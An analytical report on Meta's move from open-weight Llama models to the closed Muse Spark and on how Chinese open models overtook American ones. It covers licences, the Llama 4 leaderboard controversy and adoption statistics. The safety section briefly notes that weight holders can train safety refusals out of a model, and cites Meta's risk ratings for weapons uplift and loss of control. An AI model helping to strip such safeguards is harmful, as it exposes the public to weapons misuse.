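# Meta's Retreat from Open-Weight Llama and Its Effect on US Open Models

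## What open weights are and what Llama supplied

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, programs that learn from text to write, answer questions and produce code. From 2023 to 2025, the Llama models were the main American AI models that anyone could download and modify. Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025. That July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would be careful about what it opened. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which people can use only through Meta's products or paid interface. Meta has since resumed releasing some models for download. It released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), and Muse Spark Open in October.

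Many commentators hold that Meta's retreat left a gap which Chinese labs filled. That claim bundles together four premises:

1. Llama held up the US open ecosystem, meaning the American makers of downloadable models and the researchers, firms and tools that build on them.
2. Meta withdrew.
3. Chinese labs gained because Meta withdrew.
4. American open models are worse off as a result.

Meta's withdrawal could be real but explain little if Chinese labs won users with better models while Meta was still releasing its own. And if Llama was only one good option among several, losing it would do less harm than the claim implies.

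### What a download gives the user

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. A model is open-weight if other people can download, run and modify its weights, whatever the licence. Most of Meta's rivals kept their weights on their own servers and sold access to the models through an interface. As Time explained in July 2024, selling access lets a company protect its intellectual property, monitor how customers use the model and block bad actors.

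Someone who holds the weights can run the model on private machines, so confidential text never reaches the model's maker. They can also train it further on their own examples, producing a derivative model, and keep the same version for as long as they like, whereas the seller of a closed model can change or retire it. The same properties also create drawbacks. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights can train the safety behaviour out of the model, and Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try.

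Nothing Meta did in 2025 or 2026 removed Llama from the machines that already had it, but Meta could withhold the next model. Zuckerberg argued in the same interview that the next model matters a lot because developers can improve an old one only so far before they need a new generation to build on.

How much hardware a model needs depends on its total and active parameters. Total parameters are all the weights stored, and they largely determine how much memory the model needs. Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token (a word or piece of a word), and they largely determine the amount of computation. In a dense model, the two numbers are the same because every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far fewer active parameters than total parameters.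 *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists 400 billion total and 17 billion active parameters for Llama 4 Maverick. The smaller Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion total and 17 billion active. Maverick therefore needs about as much memory as the dense 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but very roughly a twenty-fourth of the arithmetic per token.

One way to measure the standing of open models is to count their derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) does this using the tag that names a model's parent on Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, and ignores derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Another measure is token share, the fraction of a hosting service's text that a given model processes. For quality, many people cite the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from standard benchmarks into one score. Scores from different versions of the index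 are not comparable.

### The Llama licence

Meta calls Llama open source, but it does not meet the strict definition. Besides downloadable weights, that definition requires a free licence and enough information about the data and code for others to rebuild the model, and Llama provides neither.

The Llama 3.1 licence, which Meta posted with the model on Hugging Face, is generous on its face. It grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model, and users own the modifications they make. The conditions come after that:

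- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse.
- Anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, must display "Built with Llama". The name of any distributed model that someone trained or improved with Llama or its outputs must begin with "Llama".
- Users must follow an acceptable use policy. Besides crime and fraud it rules out military uses, the operation of critical infrastructure and work on controlled substances.
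- Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence.

The user limit dates from Llama 2, when Fortune (2023) read it as a move to lock out rivals and pointed to ByteDance, the parent of TikTok. Zuckerberg gave a milder explanation on the podcast, saying Meta wanted a share of the revenue if a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon resold the model. The wording fits Fortune's reading at least as well, since the limit depends on a company's size, not on whether it resells the model. The limit applies only to user numbers in the month before release, so a start-up that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* kept the clause.

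The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to Llama 2's licence as soon as the model came out. According to the Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the user limit violates point 5 of the definition, which bars discrimination against persons or groups, and the use policy violates point 6, which bars discrimination against fields of use. Nobody can know in advance where a technology will prove useful, and the use policy's ban on work involving critical infrastructure or controlled substances also rules out beneficial work.

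About a year later the group repeated the charge in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, adding that newer Llama licences shut out everyone in the European Union. That goes too far for Llama 3.1, whose licence has no such exclusion and names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the party dealing with European users. The claim fits Llama 4 better. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum quoted a Llama 4 clause that limits EU users' rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and both Llama 4 models Meta released are multimodal.

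The Llama 2 licence (Meta, 2023) forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other language model. This ruled out distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, unless the result was another Llama. Meta dropped this restriction in July 2024, as Mitchell (2024) found by comparing the licences line by line in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*.

Meta described how it filtered its training text but did not release the text. On the day Llama 3.1 came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert complained in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy* that the company had called the data publicly available without defining the term. He also judged the licence "closer to freeware than open-source", but thought its naming rules would hardly matter to most businesses, because few of them publish the models they build. That seems right. Llama was free to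 use commercially for nearly everyone except the largest technology companies, and Lambert and Brand count its permissive licence among the reasons developers took up Llama 3.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a version tuned for conversation, and offered it free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). Fortune (2024) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had pushed for the commercial licence inside the company because he thought language models would become basic infrastructure. Llama 2 appealed to firms because it was a usable chat model that they could own. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) argued that no earlier downloadable model was a suitable substitute for products like ChatGPT, because the makers of those products had spent heavily on tuning them to human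 preferences. The largest Llama 2 model came close to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on general knowledge but trailed it badly at coding, and was far behind GPT-4 in every area.

Llama 3 followed in April 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B* ranks the larger version fifth among the 50 models Epoch AI tracked at the time, including closed ones. Meta (2024) had arranged for the big cloud services to host Llama 3, so a developer without suitable hardware could rent it from any of several suppliers.

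In July 2024 came Llama 3.1. Meta's Llama team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), described training the new 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, with almost 50 times the computation that went into the largest Llama 2. All three sizes could now take in 128,000 tokens at once and work in eight languages. The scores that Meta published with each release show how far the gap had closed in a year:

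| Test | Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.9 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 29.9 | 67.0 | 89.0 | 92.0 |

The table slightly overstates the progress, because the Llama 2 figures are for the model before conversational tuning and the Llama 3.1 figures are for the model after it. Llama 3.1 was also further behind on harder material, scoring 51.1 to Claude's 59.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Still, it was the first downloadable model comparable to the best closed ones.

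Researchers, developers and businesses wanted Llama for different reasons. The newsletter Hyperdimensional stressed that researchers could now study a frontier model with full access to its internals, and that businesses did not have to depend on a single vendor. The developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, was just as pleased with the small models, and expected the 8B to run comfortably on consumer hardware. The small models probably did more for Llama's reach, since Lambert and Brand find that models under 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of all open-model downloads. Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine* (2024) listed large firms among the users, including AT&T, Goldman Sachs, Zoom and Shopify. Shopify was running LLaVA, a Llama derivative, 40 to 60 million times a day to process product information.

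By August 2024, Llama had more than 60,000 derivatives and nearly 350 million Hugging Face downloads, according to Meta. Lambert and Brand count only 324 million Llama downloads through September 2025, probably because their count starts in November 2023 and filters out suspicious spikes. Even in their stricter data, Llama was the leading base for new derivatives in the second half of 2024, with a share that peaked at 44%.

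The premise that American open models depended on Llama is largely true of the base model, at least from the spring of 2024. Lambert and Brand show that the French company Mistral led in downloads before then. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also had open-weight models, so Llama was never the only American option. Meta also didn't own the layers around the model. Lambert pointed out in 2024 that the open stack began with Nvidia's chips and software and with Hugging Face, and that users of a model face little lock-in. Meta could stay the default only if it kept training better models than anyone else.

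### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg's open letter "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", published alongside Llama 3.1, argues that Meta loses little by releasing its models for free because it makes its money elsewhere. Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models, so giving them away would undercut their income. Lambert recognised this as an old business strategy called commoditising your complement, in which a company lowers the price of something its own product needs and so hurts rivals who sell it.

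Meta would also benefit if Llama became the standard, because it would get outside developers' improvements for free. On the podcast, Zuckerberg cited the Open Compute Project, in which Meta published its server designs, suppliers organised around them, and the company saved billions as prices fell. With tens of billions going into AI, a 10% gain in efficiency would save billions more, which would help justify giving Llama away. Having its own standard would also make Meta less dependent on other companies' models. Apple controls what Meta's apps may do on an iPhone, and Zuckerberg did not want a few sellers of closed models to have the same power over AI.

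The last part of the letter concerns everyone else. It argues that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let more people inspect them for faults. On deliberate misuse, it argues that governments and large institutions will have more computing power than criminals and can hold them in check as long as both sides have models of a similar generation. It also argues that closing models would not keep China from getting them, because most technology companies could not stop a determined spy.

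Critics interviewed by Time disputed this last point. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI said that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that a virus can spread in days while a treatment takes years to deploy. Miotti also said that Zuckerberg's answer to the risk of Chinese theft was to give the technology away. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, noted that some of the large actors are authoritarian states.

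The business reasons matter more for Meta's later conduct, though, and they can lapse. They hold only while Meta sells no model access, outsiders' contributions are worth more than secrecy, and Meta can bear the cost. Zuckerberg conceded much of this in April 2024, saying that if the model became "more of the product itself", opening it would be a harder economic decision because Meta would be commoditising itself. Asked whether Meta would give away a model that cost $10 billion, he answered: "As long as it's helping us". Lambert put the cost of Llama 3 at somewhat over $100 million and expected shareholders to take a different view at $1 billion. By November 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, Meta was projecting up to $40 billion of capital spending for the year, though that covers far more than Llama. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported a less flattering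 explanation from doubters, that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field. If they were right, Meta would have less reason to give models away once it caught up.

Zuckerberg also attached a condition to the public-interest reasons, which do not depend on Meta's finances. He said on the 2024 podcast that Meta had not committed to releasing everything and would hold a model back if some "qualitative change" in its abilities made release irresponsible. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, compared this with his statement of July 2025. The two agree in principle, so the later caution was not entirely new, but the tone had changed. In 2024 Zuckerberg was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing models for the foreseeable future. Neither statement gave a threshold for withholding a model. Patel had asked in 2024 for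 a written list of findings that would rule out an open release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point but said Meta was concentrating on everyday harms such as fraud and violence.

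## How far Meta withdrew, and why

Meta released no new open-weight model in its main line of language models between April 2025 and August 2026, but it never announced a decision to stop. During that time, its executives spoke cautiously in public and left room for more open releases. Anonymous insiders described plans to sell a closed model, and by April 2026 they had proved mostly right.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

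On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models for download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. As Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), Behemoth was far larger, with 2 trillion total and 288 billion active parameters, and Meta had used it to train the other two. Behemoth was still in training, according to *The Llama 4 Herd*.

The trouble began when Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which. The launch text, which Willison reproduced, gave that score for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with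 frequent emoticons. The downloadable version did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had not clearly broken a rule. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta did not mention that the result did not apply to the free model, which a developer choosing a model needed to know.

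Meta admitted that the version of Llama 4 was tuned for conversation and said it experiments with many variants. It denied the more serious charge that it had trained Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, said other people had failed to reproduce the results because of differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

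Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, a January 2026 summary of the interview. If so, the problem went well beyond one leaderboard, though his claim does not show that Meta trained on test answers. LeCun was founding a start-up and openly criticised Meta's new AI leaders, but they arrived after Llama 4, so that quarrel gives little reason to discount the claim.

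### The new lab and the July letter

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data. Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

The first report of a possible retreat from openness came within weeks. On 14 July, *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025) summarised a New York Times story that Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth to develop a closed model. The Times relied on two unnamed sources, and Siegler, a technology commentator, noted that Meta had not yet decided.

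The Times reported that Meta might replace Behemoth with a closed model, which is stronger evidence of a retreat from openness than dropping Behemoth would be. Mezha reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but kept delaying it because engineers doubted that it was enough of an improvement to release. Meta might have withheld a disappointing model whatever its policy on openness.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg set out Meta's new aims in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. Only one clause concerns open models. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source".

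By saying it would choose carefully what to open, Meta implied that it still expected to open something. The reason it gave for this caution was superintelligence, which it did not yet have. The next sentence commits Meta to empowering people as much as possible, which is a looser commitment than the one in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter. Meta could meet it by putting a free assistant in WhatsApp, without letting anyone download the model.

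On that day's earnings call, an analyst asked Zuckerberg whether the pursuit of superintelligence and the cost of Meta's data centres had changed his thinking about open source. According to the transcript, Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he answered that he did not think it had "particularly changed". He said Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed, and he expected it to go on sharing leading open models. He gave two reasons for holding some back. One was the safety concern from the letter. The other was that some models were getting too big for most outsiders to run, so releasing them might be "really just primarily helping competitors", whom the letter had not mentioned.

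Commentators disagreed with Zuckerberg about how much had changed. Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the change a "critical pivot" away from open-source Llama. Meta's later conduct supports that reading, though the letter's wording alone does not. Zuckerberg had told investors on the call that Llama 4.1 and 4.2 were making good progress, but Meta had released neither by the following April.

### From Avocado to Muse Spark

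On 10 December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported that Zuckerberg was focusing the company on a paid model. Meta expected to launch the model, codenamed Avocado, in the spring, and might keep it closed to control it and sell access. This report, too, relied on anonymous sources.

Just before the launch, Axios, quoted by Siegler in *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*, cited anonymous sources who said Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models "eventually". They said Meta first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure that open versions would not add new safety risks.

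Meta launched the model on 8 April 2026 as Muse Spark. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, confirmed that it was Avocado. Meta made it available in the Meta AI app and website, and offered selected partners a private preview of its programming interface. Kahn pointed out that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than rivals' closed models, since most outside developers could not even pay to build on it.

Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Zuckerberg was firmer on Threads, where he said the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Neither statement gave a date or promised the weights of Muse Spark, which Meta had just launched.

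Muse Spark was a much stronger model than the ones Meta had given away. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) put it at 52 on the Intelligence Index, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Part of the gap is because Muse Spark works through problems step by step before answering and Maverick does not. The scores are also from the version of the index used that April. By July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the original Muse Spark at 43.

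Artificial Analysis also called Muse Spark the first Meta model released without open weights. Zuckerberg's remark that Meta had always kept some things closed therefore seems to understate the change. Meta had kept research and unfinished models to itself, but the language models it launched had been downloadable. Meta did withdraw during this period, most sharply at the top of its range, where Llama 3.1 had mattered most.

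### Safety

Meta's leaders publicly cited safety as the reason. If that was the real reason, Meta would probably have found a danger that it could control on its own servers but not once other people had the weights. It would probably also have cited safety when it launched Muse Spark, and released the weights of models that did not pose the danger.

In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta said its testers could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make or use chemical or biological weapons. They rated it "high risk" in that area and "moderate or lower" for cyberattacks and loss of human control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* allows the company to deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Muse Spark's safeguards included refusing dangerous requests, detecting persistent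 misuse and monitoring users' behaviour over time. Meta can monitor users only while it runs the model itself, and anyone with the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

Wang said on Bloomberg's television programme in spring 2026 that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological risk, and that Meta could not safely contain those risks in an open release, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He added that other labs were running into the same problem. His account is consistent with the safety report, but the decision he was explaining was partly his own, because the framework gives him, as chief AI officer, a central role in rating a model's risk and approving its release.

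Meta gave no safety reason for keeping the model closed in its launch announcement, and the timing fits a safety explanation less well. Meta developed Muse Spark in the nine months before April 2026, so it had no test results for the model when Wang and others reportedly discussed a closed model in early July 2025. They might have expected a future model to be dangerous, which is roughly what Zuckerberg's letter argues. In that case, Wang's account of the test results explains why Meta kept to the plan, but not why it made the plan.

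The published assessment also did not test an open release. Meta's testers asked whether a closed launch was safe enough. They assumed that users would not have the weights, so they left out malicious retraining. A company seriously weighing an open release would also want to know how easily someone could remove the safeguards and how much more dangerous the model would then be. Meta may have studied this privately, but the report contains no such result.

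There is also the matter of what people could already download. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tasks that stand in the way of a would-be attacker. The best of the three came close:

| Test | Muse Spark | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Judging by these tests, releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added something to the chemical risk but little to the other risks. Meta's framework doesn't give much weight to this comparison with open models, because its baseline is what attackers could do without any general-purpose AI. Meta could therefore apply its rule consistently and still withhold a model whose release would have changed little. The true difference could be larger, because Muse Spark also did well on other tests of biological and chemical knowledge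 for which the report gives no open-model scores.

Zuckerberg's later remarks further weaken the safety explanation. In September 2026 he told an interviewer that safety comes from checks and balances rather than restricted access, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He was partly talking about access to products, and he repeated that Meta does not open everything, but his view of safety is still hard to reconcile with closing his best model mainly out of caution.

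### Revenue and competitors

If Meta instead wanted to make money from its models, it would keep back whatever it hoped to sell, charge for access, and release only models that did not compete with its own products.

Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for openness depended on Meta not selling access to its models. If Bloomberg's report of a paid Avocado was accurate, that argument no longer held. Meta charged nothing for the chatbot at launch, but Quartz, again citing Bloomberg, reported that it was considering paid subscriptions. When Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, came out in July 2026, Zuckerberg advertised strong models "at very low cost" (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that Meta was looking for customers, though not for large profits on each one.

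Income from selling access is unlikely to have been an urgent reason for Meta to close Muse Spark. Advertising brought in $46.6 billion of Meta's $47.5 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2025. On the July earnings call, the finance chief, Susan Li, said that Meta did not expect generative AI to be a meaningful source of revenue in 2025 or 2026.

A broader commercial motive fits better. Meta described Muse Spark as "purpose-built for Meta's products" and planned to put it into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses. Zuckerberg said on the July call that Meta usually spends a few years getting a new product to a very large number of people before it works on making money from it. Under that plan, a better assistant is valuable well before anyone pays for it, and a rival with the same weights could build the same assistant. Zuckerberg had conceded in 2024 that openness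 would be harder to justify in this situation.

Meta's costs were also rising. It planned capital spending of $66 to 72 billion for 2025 and $115 to 135 billion for 2026, mostly for infrastructure. Zuckerberg had always supported openness only if it helped Meta, and each release now gave away the results of a much larger investment.

Meta also knew from its own work how much a competitor can learn from an open model. According to Quartz, Muse Spark's training data drew on open models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company uses distillation to learn from "openly available AI models". This makes Zuckerberg's worry about helping competitors easy to believe, though it doesn't prove that the worry led Meta to withhold its own best model.

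Siegler correctly predicted in July 2025 that Meta would keep its newest models closed and release older or smaller ones selectively, as Google was already doing. He expected Meta to cite safety, and thought the reason was at least partly genuine. Safety and competitive motives are hard to separate here, because a company worried about misuse and a company worried about rivals would both hold back the strongest model and open a weaker one later.

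### Llama 4's failure and the change of leadership

The remaining explanation is that Llama 4 discredited the people and the strategy behind it. If so, the change should have come soon after April 2025 and affected the old team and its projects first, whether or not those projects were open.

Briefly's *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* reports that LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and "sidelined the entire GenAI organisation". Wang similarly named Llama 4's trajectory as the direct trigger for his move to Meta in a May 2026 interview with the podcast Core Memory, according to SuanNi's summary, *Alexandr Wang on Meta*. The new lab then rebuilt Meta's methods for training models and dropped the Llama name. LeCun, who had pushed for Llama 2's commercial licence, came to report to Wang and then left, so the company also lost a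 senior advocate of openness.

But Llama 4's failure does not clearly explain why Meta would close its next model. The problem was the model's quality, which releasing the weights did not cause. A company that has fallen behind even has a reason to stay open, because free models attract users who would not pay for a weaker one. There is also no good evidence that Wang opposed openness. The sources quoted by Axios said he wanted developers to have an American-made open option.

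The failure explains the timing, because it removed the people and plans committed to the old policy just as Meta was deciding how to spend far more on AI. Of the three explanations for closing the new model, the commercial motive is the best supported, since Zuckerberg acknowledged it himself in July 2025, long before Meta had any safety results for Muse Spark. The safety findings probably delayed an open version. The sequence of events is also consistent with the view of doubters who said in 2024 that Meta favoured openness because it was behind. Meta gave its models away while it was catching up, and closed the first one that brought it back near the front.

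## Did Chinese labs gain because Meta withdrew?

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones while Meta was pulling back, and many commentators treat Meta's retreat as a cause. Nathan Lambert has made the fullest case for this view. In August 2025 he launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project to win more investment for open models in the United States. Its founding memo, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, argues that America's best models had become more closed while China's had become more open and were taking users in research and business. Lambert expected the Chinese share to keep rising because the US and Europe were releasing so few new open models.

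Others tied the shortage to Meta. A press report from the same month, excerpted on Slashdot, pointed out that no major American open model had appeared since Llama 4. In early 2026, Lambert himself wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that 2025 "saw the end of Llama" and that Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had replaced it as the default.

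The ATOM memo puts less of the blame on Meta. Lambert wrote that the real problem was US reliance on one company to release its best models regularly, rather than Llama 4's failure to match the best models. China, by his count, had at least five labs making such releases. He published the memo only days after Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter and eight months before Meta released a closed model. If he is right, American open models were in a weak position even before Meta retreated.

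Chinese labs could have gained either by winning users with better models while Meta was still releasing its own, or by picking up people who would have used the next Llama if Meta had released one. If better models were the cause, Chinese labs should have been gaining well before the summer of 2025, and Western labs that kept releasing models should have lost ground too. If Meta's withdrawal was the cause, most of the gains should have come later, especially among the kinds of model that Meta stopped supplying.

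### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

The most detailed figures come from Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They count downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face and measure token share on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models hosted by many companies.

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A software test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model to its own servers adds one, however many employees use it. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the figures up to July 2025 but not from the later ones. Growth before and after that date is therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to compare two model families over the same months.

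| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, Chinese models | 97 million (March 2025) | 1.15 billion (March 2026) |
| Total downloads, American models | 177 million (March 2025) | 723 million (March 2026) |
| Total downloads, Qwen | 325.4 million (September 2025) | 942.1 million (March 2026) |
| Total downloads, Llama | 323.7 million (September 2025) | 476.0 million (March 2026) |
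| Qwen's share of new derivatives | 1% (January 2024) | 69% (February 2026) |
| Llama's share of new derivatives | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Meta's token share on OpenRouter | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (January 2026) |

China passed the US in total downloads in late July 2025, at about the time of Zuckerberg's letter, and Qwen passed Llama in September.

Meta's zero means only that no Llama model was among the month's ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on only those ten. OpenRouter's traffic also isn't typical. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using it in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face downloads, but found it skewed towards models that developers cannot get through an API elsewhere. Llama was available from all the big cloud services, so OpenRouter's figures probably understated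 its use. But that was also true in January 2025, when Meta had more than a third of the traffic, so the fall is probably real.

### Who was ahead before Llama 4

In July 2024 Llama 3 was still ahead of every Chinese open model. That December the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V3, which overtook the best American open model in the ratings on LMArena, now called Arena. Lambert and Brand find a similar crossover in the Artificial Analysis index late that year. DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. By the time Llama 4 came out in April 2025, Meta was trying to catch up.

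Developers had started to move even earlier. Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise as a base for derivatives to Qwen 2.5, which was released in September 2024 and took share from both Llama and Mistral. By August 2025, Llama's share of new derivatives had fallen to 15%, according to the ATOM memo. The memo uses an earlier version of the data, but if the figures are roughly comparable, 29 points of Llama's 33-point decline through February 2026 came before Meta's new caution could have had much effect.

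Some of that fall came after April 2025, so Llama 4's poor reception probably contributed. That would be a separate cause from Meta's withdrawal, because anyone who wanted Llama 4 could download it, and many developers chose something else.

OpenRouter's figures support the same conclusion. Meta's share peaked in January 2025. By June, two months after Llama 4's release, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand could see, and by August Meta had dropped out of the top ten. Developers on OpenRouter can and do switch models easily. A model that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of the tokens by January, while DeepSeek had fallen to 31.1%. Meta could have lost its position there by going a few months without a competitive model, even with no change of policy.

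Longpre and colleagues date the American decline even earlier. In the revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Google, Meta and OpenAI together account for 40 to 60% of downloads before late 2022 and only a marginal share by 2025. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Their data count at most one download per user, per model, per day, which removes many automated repeats. Their main analysis also ignores downloads of models more than a year old, because old software often keeps fetching models that nobody really uses.

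The first part of that decline has little to do with Llama. The study covers every kind of model, including image generators and models that sort or search text, and the early gains went to hobbyists and online communities that adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion. The figures for the study's last year, when Meta released Llama 4, are more relevant. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%, with DeepSeek and Qwen alone taking 14%.

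China leads in both versions of the study, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the method. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which draws on the same research project, gives China 44.2% and the US 27.9% of about 6 billion downloads. The national shares are much lower in the revised study because it attributes about 58% of downloads to unaffiliated users and international online groups, compared with 21% in the version The Decoder reported. Many of these users and groups repackage models that companies made.

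So Chinese labs had better open models, and were winning developers, before Meta pulled back. But the national totals also contain the best evidence that Chinese labs filled a gap Meta left. China's lead over the US grew from only 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million by March 2026. About 95% of that lead built up after Meta had released its last Llama, and more Llama releases might have prevented some of it.

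### How fast Llama would have had to grow

By a rough calculation from Lambert and Brand's figures, Llama gained about 152 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, while Qwen gained about 617 million, roughly four times as many.

Llama got 152 million downloads in those six months. If new Llama models had attracted extra downloads without taking any from Chinese labs, Llama would have needed 580 million downloads to close China's lead of 428 million, or 3.8 times what it got. If every extra Llama download had replaced a Chinese one, each would have narrowed the gap by two, by adding one to the American total and taking one from the Chinese. Llama would then have needed 214 million extra downloads, for a total of 366 million, or 2.4 times what it got.

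That works out at between 61 and 97 million downloads a month. In February 2026, the eight leading makers of open models after Qwen, including Meta and DeepSeek, had 71.2 million combined. Meta alone would have had to come close to that total or exceed it. This is possible, since Qwen had 153.6 million that month, but Meta would have needed a success on something like Qwen's scale, which would have taken more than continuing to release models.

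Google's record supports this. It released new versions of Gemma, its open-weight family, in July 2024 and March 2025, yet Lambert and Brand describe Gemma's adoption as stagnant next to Qwen's. From May 2025 to March 2026, Gemma and Llama each had about 10% of new derivatives. Mistral also kept releasing open models, but its share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 57% in December 2023 to at most 4% in February 2026, when all European labs together had 4%. Llama took some of that share in 2024, so Qwen does not account for all of the loss.

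More recent figures come from Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which lists 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year, according to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The figure for Qwen is 2,045 million, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion, but TNW traced that number to the company's own statement. If Meta had matched Google, it would have gained another 191 million downloads, about a tenth of the gap between it and Qwen. These totals are not comparable with Lambert and Brand's, because Hugging Face also counts types of model that they leave out.

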